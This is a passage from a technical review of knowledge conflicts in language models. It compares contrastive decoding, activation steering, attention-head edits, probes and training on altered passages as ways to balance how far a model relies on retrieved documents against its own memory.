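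ARR's average score on Natural Questions and three other ordinary benchmarks was about 1 to 1.4 points below greedy decoding on three models and 1.9 points above it on Llama3-8B. ARR beat greedy decoding in 8 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark. Jiang and colleagues' overall averages look better because they include TriState-Bench.

Models answer two thirds of the questions in TriState-Bench correctly from memory, which also inflates the scores of any method that relies on memory. Llama3-8B averages 61.50 across the three states with no document, almost the same as the 61.67 it averages with ARR. But for Mistral and Qwen, ARR beats the no-document baseline by about 16 and 14 points.

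Whether ARR's gain in resistance outweighs its losses on other cases depends on how often documents are false. On Llama2-13B's TriState-Bench scores, ARR breaks even when there is about one resistance case for every seven correction cases. The tradeoff is much worse for the chat version, where correction fell from 77.0 to 59.2 and agreement from 73.0 to 62.3, while resistance rose only from 0.5 to 11.0. Jiang and colleagues report this as a limitation and suggest that the model was worse at recalling facts than at using the context.

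### Why CAD helped in 2023 and hurt here

In the 2023 tests by Shi and colleagues, CAD with α = 1 raised LLaMA-30B's exact match on unaltered Natural Questions passages by about 10 points. In the 2026 tests, CAD with the same α lowered exact match from 31.61% to 14.76% for Llama3-8B and from 60.35% to 21.85% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The 2026 tables and examples show that wordy or truncated answers cause part of the loss. On correction items, where the model should follow the document, Qwen with CAD scored 25.75% on exact match but 49.65 on F1, so many answers that failed exact match still shared words with the reference. But its F1 under greedy decoding was 93.32, and F1 can't distinguish a long correct answer from a partly wrong one.

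The newer models also had less room to improve. Three of the four base models already scored between 86% and 92% on correction with greedy decoding, whereas LLaMA-30B scored below 10% on NQ-Swap in 2023. This probably explains why CAD helps less now, but no experiment has isolated this factor.

The date of the model isn't the whole explanation. In the 2024 tests by Wang and colleagues, CAD raised the same Llama3-8B's score on NQ-Swap from 47.81% to 77.94% but lowered its scores on ordinary passages. Jiang and colleagues did not use NQ-Swap, and in their nearest equivalent, the correction state, CAD cut the score by more than half. The two groups' setups clearly differ, since Llama3-8B with greedy decoding scored 51.42% on HotpotQA in Wang's tests and 18.56% in Jiang's.

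These results would fit together if contrastive decoding shortens answers when the passage and prompt raise the odds of stopping, and lengthens them when they lower those odds. It may have shortened LLaMA-30B's answers into a form that passes exact match and lengthened Llama3-8B's into one that fails it. This is a conjecture, since nobody has measured the odds of stopping in both settings.

A later comparison, *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reduces the problem by using F1 for free-form answers and choosing each method's strength on separate development data. Across six instruction-tuned models, CAD gained 7.8 points over ordinary sampling on passages altered to support a false answer but lost 2.1 on ordinary passages. AdaCAD gained 3.2 points on the altered passages and 0.1 on the ordinary ones. CAD therefore still makes models rely more on the context, as Shi and colleagues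 intended.

### When a false document makes the model confident

The main danger for ARR is the second row of the Washington table, where a false passage raises the model's confidence. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports that one of the models it tested, Qwen2.5-7B, was more confident when misleading context had turned its correct answers wrong than when it had answered correctly without context. ARR's gate would tend to treat this higher confidence as evidence for the document. Among the base models, ARR's resistance score was also lowest on Qwen2.5-7B, at 15.75. This is consistent with the problem but doesn't prove it, because the two studies used different questions and measures.

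Plausible errors are also the ones models accept most readily. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) altered the answers in documents by varying amounts and tested six commercial and open models. When the models' own answer was right and the document's was wrong, they adopted the document's answer between 31% and 63% of the time. They did so less often when the alteration was extreme. For example, GPT-4o's unaided answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, while the true figure was 30 mg. It accepted an altered passage that gave 45 mg but kept to 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg. The models were also less likely to follow a document when they had been confident in their own answer before seeing it.

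Other gates have similar weaknesses. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) returns to the no-document distribution when the document has barely changed the probabilities and the model was already confident without it. In one example, a passage about US relations with China mentions a major announcement in 1978. Ordinary decoding with the passage, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all gave 1978 as the year relations were normalized, while the new method kept the right answer, January 1, 1979. But a convincing false passage changes the probabilities a lot, so the first condition fails and the method uses the document. The test also favored the gate, because Tao and Agrawal kept only questions that the model had answered correctly and with high confidence, and confidence is one of the gate's two signals. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the method gained only 0.3 points over ordinary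 sampling on altered passages and 0.1 on ordinary ones.

Lee and colleagues check the answer's text instead of gating on probabilities. Their method keeps the model's first answer if its words appear in the passage and otherwise tries up to two contrastive replacements. It gained 12.5 points on altered passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones. They also compared signals for choosing which answers CAD should replace. On NQ-Swap, the text check caught 99.5% of the answers repeated from memory, compared with about 55% for the model's answer probability. This is a strong result for faithfulness, but the check gives no protection against a false document. If the model answers "John Adams" after reading the altered passage, the check accepts the answer because the name appears there.

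## Can reliance on context be adjusted inside the network?

Activation steering changes the network's computation, whereas decoding methods adjust the scores after the network has computed them. At each token position, a transformer keeps a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The final version determines the logits. If hidden states differ consistently between answers taken from the context and answers taken from memory, the difference defines a direction. Software can then shift the state along that direction while the model runs, without changing the weights or the prompt.

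### One passage, two instructions

Finding such a direction requires cases that differ only in which source the model should use. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) creates them by adding an instruction either to use only the context or to ignore it. For example, a passage says that the capital of France is London, and the question asks for the capital of France. The right answer is London under the first instruction and Paris under the second. The paper measures pair accuracy, which gives credit only when the model answers both versions correctly, so a model that always follows the passage scores zero.

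A language model wrote most of the passages to support false answers, such as Tehran being the capital of Madagascar. Two harder sets tested whether the skill carried over. One required an extra step of reasoning, and the other used the context to redefine part of an arithmetic problem. For example, if the context includes 5 = 9, then (5 + 1)/2 is 5 according to the context and 3 according to memory.

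Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the attention components of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 2,048 examples. The fine-tuned model got about 90% of new pairs right, compared with about 88% for the untuned model with ten worked examples in its prompt. On the extra-step questions, the fine-tuned model lost a little accuracy and the prompted one lost a lot. Both did much worse on arithmetic.

### Finding the layers

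To find where the instruction takes effect, the researchers ran the model on both versions of a prompt and copied the attention outputs of some layers, at the last token, from one run into the other. If the answer flips, those layers carry the instruction or something that depends on it. A 32-layer model has more than four billion possible sets of layers, so they did not test every set. Instead, they widened a range of layers until the other run's answer became probable somewhere in the network, trimmed the range from the bottom, and then added any later layers that suppressed the answer.

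Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer in either direction. But the context's answer didn't become probable until after layer 24, which suggests that the earlier layers carry the instruction and later ones retrieve the answer. The memorized answer and the context's answer entered through different sets of layers, although both seemed to depend on layer 24. This order is consistent with Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that, across the layers of their 31 models, the probabilities of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

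### A single adjustable value

Minder and colleagues then looked for one direction u, of length 1, in the hidden state h after layer 16. The dot product u·h gives the state's current value along u, and steering replaces that value with a chosen number c:

$$h' = h + (c - u\cdot h)\,u$$

If the current value along u is 2 and c is −6, the software subtracts 8u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. To learn u, they kept the model's weights fixed, swapped the value along u between runs with opposite instructions, and adjusted u until the swap flipped the answer as reliably as possible. For Llama, they set c to 6 to favor the context and −6 to favor memory.

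They tested the direction by deleting the instruction from the prompt and setting c by hand. The fine-tuned model got 83% of pairs right, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The direction also worked in versions of Llama 3.1 that were not fine-tuned on the task. The ordinary instruct model reached 73%, far above its score with written instructions. The base model, which has no instruction tuning, did better than the steered fine-tuned model when its prompt included ten examples, but scored 0% without them. Steering had relatively little effect on a fine-tuned base model, perhaps because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found u.

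Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each have their own direction for adjusting reliance on context, and these directions also transferred to the models' untuned versions. Steering along them worked about as well as written instructions, or better. The steering values were −100 for memory and 150 for context in Gemma, but 5 for memory and −5 for context in Mistral. The sign and scale have no inherent meaning, so each model needs its own calibration.

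### What one direction shows about the choice

The transfer to untuned models is the most informative result because it suggests that fine-tuning used a direction that already existed. Across versions of Llama, pair accuracy correlated strongly (0.908) with how far apart the two instructions pushed the value along u, so models that handle the instruction well seem to use this direction.

How a model chooses without an instruction is much less clear. The training procedure picked u for its ability to flip answers, and such a search can find a direction that changes answers when it is adjusted but that the model seldom uses. The correlation is evidence against this, but it comes from prompts with explicit instructions. Minder and colleagues leave open whether the direction also affects other kinds of instruction-following. They call it fundamental, which seems fair for a switch between two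 instructed behaviors but more speculative for ordinary prompts.

Other layers still have to supply the answers, since the direction doesn't contain them. Steering toward the context worked better when the model could copy the answer, as with "(5 + 1)/2 = 7", than when it had to calculate with a changed value. The setting is also unrelated to truth, so at −6 Llama should repeat an outdated memory as readily as a correct one.

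### Steering with sparse features

Each number in a hidden state contributes to many unrelated concepts, so adjusting the state to change one behavior can disturb others. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the state into a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the state. Ideally, each feature represents one concept.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used these features in a method called SpARE. They gave models questions with false passages and sorted the hidden states by whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. They kept the few features that best predicted the outcome and recorded each one's average value when the model used the source it was associated with. To steer toward memory, the method changes feature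 i from its current value z_i using

$$z_i^- = \min(z_i, z_{C,i}), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(z_{M,i} - z_i, 0)$$

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)\, f_i$$

Here z_C and z_M are the average values of the context and memory features, f_i is the direction that feature i adds to the state, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a context feature averages 4 and is currently 3, while a memory feature averages 5 and is currently 1. With α at 1, the edit subtracts 3 from the context feature and adds 4 to the memory feature. Swapping z_C and z_M steers the model toward the context instead.

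The table gives exact match scores for Llama3-8B. The memory columns show how often the model gave the memorized answer when steered toward memory, and the context columns show how often it gave the passage's answer when steered toward the context. Macnoise is another set of questions with false passages.

| Method | NQ-Swap, memory | NQ-Swap, context | Macnoise, memory | Macnoise, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
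| No steering | 26.6 | 42.7 | 19.0 | 69.4 |
| Adding one fixed vector | 37.9 | 51.9 | 26.2 | 73.0 |
| CAD | 33.7 | 65.7 | 28.6 | 78.7 |
| Examples in the prompt | 43.7 | 73.4 | 29.5 | 51.8 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 77.7 | 30.7 | 92.2 |

CAD normally suppresses memory, so Zhao and colleagues presumably reversed its contrast to steer toward memory. Averaged over three models and both datasets, SpARE beat CAD by about 15 points when steering toward context but only 6 when steering toward memory. SpARE's best memory score was below 48%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker memory results to the models' existing preference for context, which makes them harder to steer in the other direction.

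The edit needs to both remove and add features. With removal alone, the model gave neither the answer in the context nor the one from memory, and with addition alone, it did worse than with no steering. The method changes only the last token of the prompt and needs an autoencoder trained for the model. The tests used short answers, so its effect on long answers or multi-step reasoning is unknown.

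Later work has improved parts of this approach. *REAL* (2025) ranks layers by how well a classifier can tell the two behaviors apart in each. For Llama3-8B, it added layers 5, 11 and 12 to SpARE's layers 13 to 16, and steering all seven raised exact match substantially over no steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse features steer much better than earlier tests suggested when researchers label them using annotated datasets instead of a language model's descriptions. They still did worse than prompting on AxBench, a benchmark for steering text toward chosen concepts. AxBench doesn't test knowledge conflicts, but the result is a reason for caution about SpARE, because Zhao and colleagues compared it with examples in the prompt but not with a plain instruction.

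### Heads whose effect reverses

Another approach targets attention heads, as DeCoRe does when it switches off retrieval heads to create a contrast. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) scores every head by its importance to the memorized answer and to the context's answer. It calls the top 5% for the memorized answer memory heads and the top 5% for the context's answer context heads. Switching off the memory heads should make the model favor the context, and vice versa.

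This works only if a head keeps the same role. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many don't (they are a different group from the Li and colleagues who wrote *Contrastive Decoding*). They gave Gemma questions about capitals with either one false sentence or a persuasive false paragraph, and removed heads one at a time. The table shows how removing a head changed the probability of the context's answer, for the four heads whose removal raised it most after the false sentence.

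| Head removed | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The effect reversed for two of the four. Li and colleagues call these context heads, although by the earlier definition a head whose removal helps the context's answer would be a memory head. Under either label, the reversal means that an edit chosen using one kind of false document can have the opposite effect on another.

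Edits also interfere with each other. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the memorized answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the single best head raised it to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten brought it back down to 0.14. Each head takes the output of earlier layers as input, so an early edit changes the input to later heads. Layer 24 in Minder and colleagues' study also seems to play a role that depends on its input, loading whichever answer the instruction calls for.

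Li and colleagues' remedy is JuICE ("Just Run Twice"). It scores attention heads on four examples with varying degrees of conflict and keeps only the heads that never hurt the desired answer, usually about five. The model first runs normally while the software saves those heads' outputs. In a second run, the software adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, so each adjustment is based on an unmodified run. Across six models and 11 datasets, JuICE beat head removal and a plain instruction in most cases, and it could recover memorized answers even when persuasive paragraphs contradicted them. The models had no instruction tuning, though, so the plain instruction was a weak baseline.

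*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) applied JuICE to a different problem, contradictions within a model's own memory. On synthetic biographies its success rate ranged from 0.839 for Qwen3-4B to 0.994 for OPT-2.7B. It did worse on real-world conflicts, where fewer heads seemed to determine the answer.

### Probing for conflicts in retrieval systems

Hidden states can also reveal that a conflict exists. Zhao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the hidden state whether a passage contradicted the model's memory, and they worked best in the middle layers. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) builds a retrieval method, ProbeRAG, around such a probe. GPT-4o first splits the retrieved text into single facts, and the software keeps the ten most similar to the question. A small probe reads the model's hidden state for each fact and marks those that conflict with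 memory. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to attend to the marked facts, using the loss

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{mean}(1 - a_{ij})$$

where a_ij is the attention that token i gives to token j in a marked fact, and λ is 0.1. Accuracy was best with λ between 0.1 and 0.3 and fell at higher values, so more attention to conflicting facts is not always better.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was 97% accurate on facts like those it was trained on and 82% to 88% accurate on three question-answering benchmarks. The table shows the model's exact-match score on questions with altered passages.

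| Method | ConFiQA, single-step | *SQuAD*, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 49.0 | 46.0 |
| CAD | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| AdaCAD | 48.1 | 51.2 |
| ProbeRAG without the probe | 86.4 | 44.1 |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7 | 53.3 |

Most of the gain on ConFiQA remains without the probe, so it probably comes from fine-tuning, which used 13,500 ConFiQA examples. The probe matters more on SQuAD, where fine-tuning without it did slightly worse than the original model. With Qwen3-8B, AdaCAD outscored ProbeRAG on the altered SQuAD questions, 67.4% to 55.7%, which is an exception to the claim that ProbeRAG is best across all datasets and models.

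Like the signals that AdaCAD and COIECD use, the probe can't identify which source is right, so ProbeRAG would give extra attention to a false document that contradicts the model's correct memory.

### Cost, direction and access

| Method | Model runs | Can push toward | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | two per token | context, or memory if reversed | logits |
| Minder's direction | one | either | hidden states in one layer, a fine-tuned model to find the direction |
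| SpARE | one | either | hidden states, a sparse autoencoder |
| JuICE | two | either | outputs of individual heads, four examples |
| ProbeRAG | several before the answer | context | weights for fine-tuning, a second model to split the text |

Steering with a direction or with sparse features avoids CAD's second run, but it requires repeating the preparation for each family of models. Steering also needs deeper access to the model than CAD does, because software has to change the network's internal state while it runs. The largest models steered toward context or memory in these studies had about 9 billion parameters.

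Steering a model toward its memory is more useful when a document has to stay in the prompt, since anyone who already knows that a document is false can leave it out. Minder and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main argument of an opinion article and then for criticisms of it. The first answer should be based on the article, while the second should draw more on what the model already knows.

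## What does training on altered documents teach a model?

Unlike decoding and steering methods, training changes a model's weights, so the new balance between context and memory holds under ordinary decoding. To teach a model to rely on its context, the training data must include passages that contradict the model's memory, because the model can answer from memory whenever the two agree. The easiest way to produce such passages is to use software to change the answers in existing ones.

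### How software alters a passage

Entity substitution, the method behind the Germany and Taiwan example, starts with a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer. Longpre and colleagues use spaCy, a language-processing program, to check whether the answer is a person, organization, location, date or number, and drop the question if it is none of these. The software then chooses a replacement, substitutes it for every mention of the answer in the passage, and records it as the new correct answer to the same question.

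There are several ways to choose the replacement. The table's examples come from a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. Human graders read 80 to 100 examples of each kind, judged whether the replacement fit grammatically, and marked the words that answered the question. An answer counted as correct if it matched the replacement.

| Substitution | Replacement | Example | Fluent | Correct |
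|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | the original answer | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Alias | another name for the same thing | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Popularity | something of the same type, with a chosen level of fame | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Corpus | another answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | an answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% | not graded |

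Researchers usually use corpus substitution for training. Passages altered this way score 14 points lower on fluency and 9 points lower on correctness than the originals. In nearly one in five altered passages, a careful reader would not pick the answer that the software recorded. The fluency grade also covers only grammar. For example, the name of the fashion designer Mary Quant fits the sentence grammatically, but few readers would believe the resulting claim.

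Replacing a name with an alias changes no facts, but T5 gave neither name on at least 15% of the passages with an alias. Some of the disruption that altered passages cause must therefore come from the changed wording rather than a conflict with memory.

### Adding altered copies to the training set

Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on Natural Questions with retrieved passages, then trained it again with extra examples. For every retrieved passage that contained a replaceable answer, they added a copy with a corpus substitution. The copies increased the size of the training set by 25%.

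The copies work because the same question now appears with two passages and two correct answers. Suppose a model ignores the passage and always gives "Germany" a probability of p and "Taiwan" 1 − p. Its training loss on the pair is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the correct answers:

$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p) \;\ge\; 2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$$

A model that only memorizes the question can't reduce the loss below its value at p = one half, but a model that reads the passage can bring it close to zero. In Goyal and colleagues' terms, the copy turns a redundant example into a context-critical one.

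The table gives the memorization ratio on altered passages and exact match on unaltered ones, before and after adding the copies.

| Questions | Memorization ratio | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New questions, answer seen in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New questions, answer not seen in training | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA (questions about news articles) | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

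The model almost stopped giving memorized answers. Its accuracy on the training questions fell by 6 points, as expected if it had been answering some of them from memory. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points on new questions with unseen answers and by 4.4 points on NewsQA, where memorized answers are least useful.

Fewer memorized answers can't explain the gain on unseen answers, since the ratio there was only 1.5% to begin with. The model may have been giving answers from other training questions, which aren't included in the ratio. Or the altered copies may have helped simply by adding examples in which the passage contains the answer. Longpre and colleagues did not compare them with an equal number of extra unaltered examples, so the two effects can't be separated. They also don't report how often the retrained model gave the substituted answer, which can't be determined from the ratio alone.

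### A model that gives two answers

A single answer doesn't show the user whether it came from the passage or from memory. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 to give both, labelled "contextual" and "parametric". Each question in the training set can appear with up to four passages:

| Passage | Contextual answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Ukraine borders seven countries, including Belarus and Romania | Ukraine | Ukraine |
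| Altered: Brazil borders the same seven countries | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random: a text about the Hindu sage Valmiki | unanswerable | Ukraine |

The training data was Natural Questions with passages that people had marked as containing the answer. It had 85,540 original examples, the same number each of empty and random ones, and 30,653 altered ones made by corpus substitution. To see what each ingredient adds, Neeman and colleagues also trained models that give only the contextual answer. These are the results for T5 with 11 billion parameters, on 1,365 test questions:

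| Training data | Original passages | Altered passages | Abstains on random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages only | 79.34 | 66.81 | not trained to |
| With altered passages | 80.73 | 79.63 | not trained to |
| With empty and random passages | 80.81 | 69.30 | 27.69 |
| With all of them | 78.32 | 84.98 | 99.34 |
| With all of them, two answers | 78.10 | 84.91 | 99.49 |

Altered passages and unanswerable examples work better together than alone. Training on altered passages raised scores on altered tests by about 13 points, and adding unanswerable examples raised them by another 5. Having the model give a second answer barely lowered its scores.

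Altered passages also improved abstention, which is more surprising. A model trained on 85,540 random passages still answered most questions that came with a random passage, and only adding altered passages fixed this. The version that gives two answers, one from the passage and one from memory, failed 879 times, and each time its two answers were the same. In 176 of these failures, the answer came from the random passage, and in the rest it was usually what the model remembered. Asked who won a wrestling match, for example, it gave the same wrong wrestler twice. The random examples do penalize this, because their contextual answer should be "unanswerable". But without altered passages, no training example has two different names as its answers, so whenever the model gives a name as its contextual answer, it can repeat the one it remembers.

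The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. When trained without altered passages, the smaller T5, with 770 million parameters, abstained on 63.81% of random passages, against 35.60% for the larger model in the same two-answer setup. Adding altered passages to the training data took both above 98%. Neeman and colleagues trained each model once and chose its final version by its score on original passages, not by how well it abstained. Random passages are also easier to recognize as useless than the on-topic but unhelpful passages that retrievers return and that later methods use for training.

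### Is the remembered answer really remembered?

The second answer does not come only from memory, because its accuracy changes with the passage. In the full two-answer model, that accuracy was 31.14% with no passage, 30.18% with a random one, 44.69% with an altered one and 74.87% with the original.

The altered passage probably helps the model recall the original answer because everything around the swapped name is still true. One passage says the actor Freddie Highmore was the first person to step onto the lunar surface. The model gave "Freddie Highmore" as the contextual answer and "Neil Armstrong" as the remembered one, and the words about the moon can serve as a hint. The model scores high with original passages because the two answers always matched for those passages in training.

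Agreement between the two answers is therefore weak evidence that the model knew the fact independently. The model also sometimes gives the substituted name as both answers, as it did with Robert Remak after a passage that credited him with founding psychoanalysis. The two answers were identical on 18.46% of altered passages, far better than the 92.45% for a model trained without unanswerable examples.

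The model's memory was also limited. On questions whose answers never appeared in the training data, Neeman and colleagues found that the remembered answer was right 7.40% of the time when the model was given no passage. Larger current models store far more facts, but these experiments can't show how well they would keep remembered answers separate from answers found in the passage.

### Ranking the sources

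*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) sets an explicit order of priority in which a relevant passage outranks the model's memory, and memory outranks an irrelevant passage. A passage counts as relevant only if it logically implies an answer, so a passage on the right topic can still be irrelevant.

Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, chooses the training target accordingly. If M is the model before this training, M′ the model after it, q the question and c the passage, the aim is

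$$M'(c, q) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } c \text{ is relevant} \\ M(q) & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

where a is the answer the passage supports, including a false one if the passage is altered. M(q) is what the model answered without any passage. The target also names the source in brackets, such as "from context" or "irrelevant context", so the model learns to judge relevance along with the answer.

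The model's own answer can be a useful training target even when it is wrong. Suppose the model, asked without a passage which country borders both Belarus and Romania, gives "Moldova" a probability of 0.7 and "Ukraine" 0.1. The question is then paired with the Valmiki passage. Standard training data sets "Ukraine" as the target, so the pull toward that answer is 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. Nothing in the passage supports it, so the model can only learn it by memorizing. With "Moldova" as the target, the pull is only 0.3, and the model mainly learns that this passage should not change its answer. The model stays wrong about Moldova, but the example no longer teaches it to ignore documents.

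Li and colleagues built their training data from four question sets, including TriviaQA and a version of *SQuAD* with unanswerable questions. To alter a passage, they prompted T5 to write fake answers and chose a plausible one. Software then replaced every mention of the original answer with the fake one, as in entity substitution. For example, an altered passage about the dissolution of the Warsaw Pact placed the meeting in Russia instead of Hungary.

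They measured how often a model followed an altered passage on questions that all of their untuned models could answer unaided. They compared the method with standard fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the true answer whether or not the passage is relevant. On PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, the new method scored 24 times as high as standard fine-tuning and did about equally well on ordinary passages. A score can't exceed 100%, so the standard model followed the altered passages at most about 4% of the time. The large multiple is therefore due as much to standard fine-tuning's low score as to the new method's high one.

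The other test used on-topic passages that didn't contain the answer. The score was the share of replies with less than half of their words in the passage. The retrained 540-billion-parameter model scored 6 times as high as it did with standard fine-tuning and 1.6 times as high as before any fine-tuning. The score measures how often a model avoids copying, not whether its answers are correct. When asked how British art survived in Normandy and given a passage about Norman art in Britain, the retrained model answered "In museums", which counts as a success although it looks like a guess.

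The method is also robust only to irrelevant text. It is designed to favor a relevant passage over memory even when the passage is false, so it should do well in correction cases and badly in resistance cases.

### Clean examples without any altered passages

Training without altered passages still produces a good part of the gain that Li and colleagues report. They attribute most of that gain to the altered passages, and removing these from the training mix did make results worse. The table gives the share of altered TriviaQA passages that models followed after training on no altered passages.

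| Training data | PaLM, 62 billion | T5, largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Standard targets for every passage | 15% | 37% |
| Knowledge-aware targets, passage relevant if it contains the answer | 20% | 51% |
| Knowledge-aware targets, stricter test of relevance | 33% | 54% |
| The same, leaving out TriviaQA | 52% | 69% |

The stricter test also required the passage to share words with the question and to pass an automatic check that it implied the answer. Even so, leaving out TriviaQA worked best, because its passages come from a search system and many mention the answer without supporting it. A model that had never trained on TriviaQA followed TriviaQA's altered passages more often than one that had.

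Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) found a similar effect in readers that take in many passages at once. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, they trained such a reader on Natural Questions with different numbers of retrieved passages. With one passage per question, the text contained the answer 48.5% of the time, and the memorization ratio was 14.1%. With 100 passages, the text contained the answer 88.7% of the time, and the reader's memorization ratio was 1.5% when they tested it on a single altered passage.

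In Jeripity Venkata's interpretation of this experiment, the low ratio therefore didn't depend on having a lot of evidence in the prompt. Training on passages that usually held the answer was enough. On TriviaQA, the ratio fell less in the same comparison, from 34.8% to 13.3%. Giving the reader all 100 passages at test time lowered it further, to 8.5%.

Altered passages are still useful when the model already knows the answer, because clean examples are then redundant. These results suggest also removing the passages that teach a model to ignore its context.

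### Do the false answers stick?

Training a model on thousands of altered passages might teach it the false facts they contain. To check, Li and colleagues asked the retrained models the same TriviaQA questions without a passage and counted the answers that matched the false ones. The share rose from 6.1% to 7.2% for the smaller T5 and from 0.6% to 0.7% for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The other three models changed by less than a point. The shares weren't zero before training, presumably because some of the invented answers were mistakes the models already made.

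In Neeman and colleagues' tests, the full two-answer model recalled 31.14% of answers with no passage, compared with 27.69% for a model trained only to answer from memory. These results suggest that models associate the false answers with the passages that contain them. Longpre and colleagues' results on Natural Questions also support this, since accuracy on unaltered passages fell only for questions the model had trained on.

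### A larger stock of altered passages

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applied entity substitution on a larger scale. Its software produced 99,094 altered items from 174,640 questions in the SQuAD and TriviaQA training sets, in about five and a half hours on one computer. The software draws replacements from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers, sorted into eight types, and rejects any that are much longer or shorter than the original or already occur in the passage. Of the discarded questions, 64% had answers that the software didn't recognize as named entities, so the dataset largely lacks yes/no questions and descriptive answers.

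A check of 200 items, all from the *SQuAD* half, found no errors, but it tested only whether the software had carried out the replacement, not whether a person would choose the new answer. About 18% of the corpus substitutions by Longpre and colleagues failed on that second point.

Two of the three examples that Ju and colleagues print have problems. In one, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the passage mentions the Amritsar White Sox. In the other, the recorded answer to a question about the rufiyaa, a currency, is Sri Lanka, but the passage still names the Maldives. This may be an error only in the printed table, but if the dataset contains it too, training on that item would reward the model for contradicting its passage.

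The software also doesn't change pronouns, so a passage can refer to a newly named person with the old person's "he" or "she". An AI research agent carried out the project from the idea to the draft, with human supervision and checking. Ju and colleagues leave training a model on the dataset to later work, and nobody appears to have published such a model yet. The T5 results suggest that anyone who trains one should add unanswerable examples, which the dataset lacks.

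### Learning to spot the edit

A serious objection to this training is that the model may learn to recognize crude edits instead of learning to read. If a passage about the moon landing mentions Freddie Highmore, the name stands out, and a model could pick it as the answer without considering the question. That habit would be useless with a false passage written to be convincing.

Neeman and colleagues found a hint of this in their results. The full two-answer model scored 84.91% on altered passages and 78.10% on the originals, though the questions were the same. They suggest the model may be detecting that the altered text is unnatural, but consider the effect minor. Wording could also explain part of the gap. In 14 of the 73 cases where the two-answer model was marked wrong on an original passage and the plain model was marked right, the two-answer model's answer was correct but worded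 differently, such as "Napoleon" for "Napoleon Bonaparte". This is less likely with a swapped-in name, which has just one form in the passage. Asking about another detail of an altered passage would help separate the explanations, because a model that only picks out the odd name would answer wrongly.

Stronger evidence comes from tests that change the kind of altered text. In the ProbeRAG experiments, fine-tuning on ConFiQA's altered passages gave a large gain on ConFiQA but none on altered *SQuAD* passages. Chen and colleagues found an even sharper failure when they trained a calibrator, a small separate program that predicts whether to trust the reader's answer. It was supposed to abstain when the retrieved passages supported two different answers. They created these conflicts by swapping names in half of the passages that held the answer, retrieving passages for another reading of an ambiguous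 question, or mixing passages from the 2018 and 2021 editions of Wikipedia.

| Calibrator trained on | Swapped names | Ambiguous questions | Different years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | 98.60 | 13.62 | 28.57 |
| Ambiguous questions | 42.15 | 87.93 | 79.76 |
| Different years | 37.15 | 40.40 | 92.86 |
| All three | 98.22 | 54.46 | 72.62 |

The calibrator trained on swapped names was almost perfect on swapped names and nearly useless on real disagreements. The one trained on ambiguous questions transferred better, although it had about 5,000 pairs of examples, compared with 36,000 for the first. Half of the test items call for an answer and half for abstention, so a program that always answered would score 50% if every item counted equally. Some scores are as low as 13.62, which suggests that the figures count only the conflicting items, or only pairs with both items right. The test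 with different years has only 55 pairs by the paper's count.

The objection that models learn to spot marks of editing is weaker for the readers in the other studies, which learn to follow a passage, than for a calibrator, which learns to detect conflicts. After training on altered copies, T5 became more accurate on unaltered news articles, which contain no edits to detect. PaLM also followed altered passages more often after training on clean ones, so it can't have learned to do so from marks of editing.

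Xie and colleagues found that models already accept fluent false passages, which the objection concerns, more readily than passages with swapped names. Training on swapped names therefore targets the cases where models are least faithful to the context. A model that already accepts a fluent false passage needs no training to follow it, and training on altered passages doesn't help it reject one.

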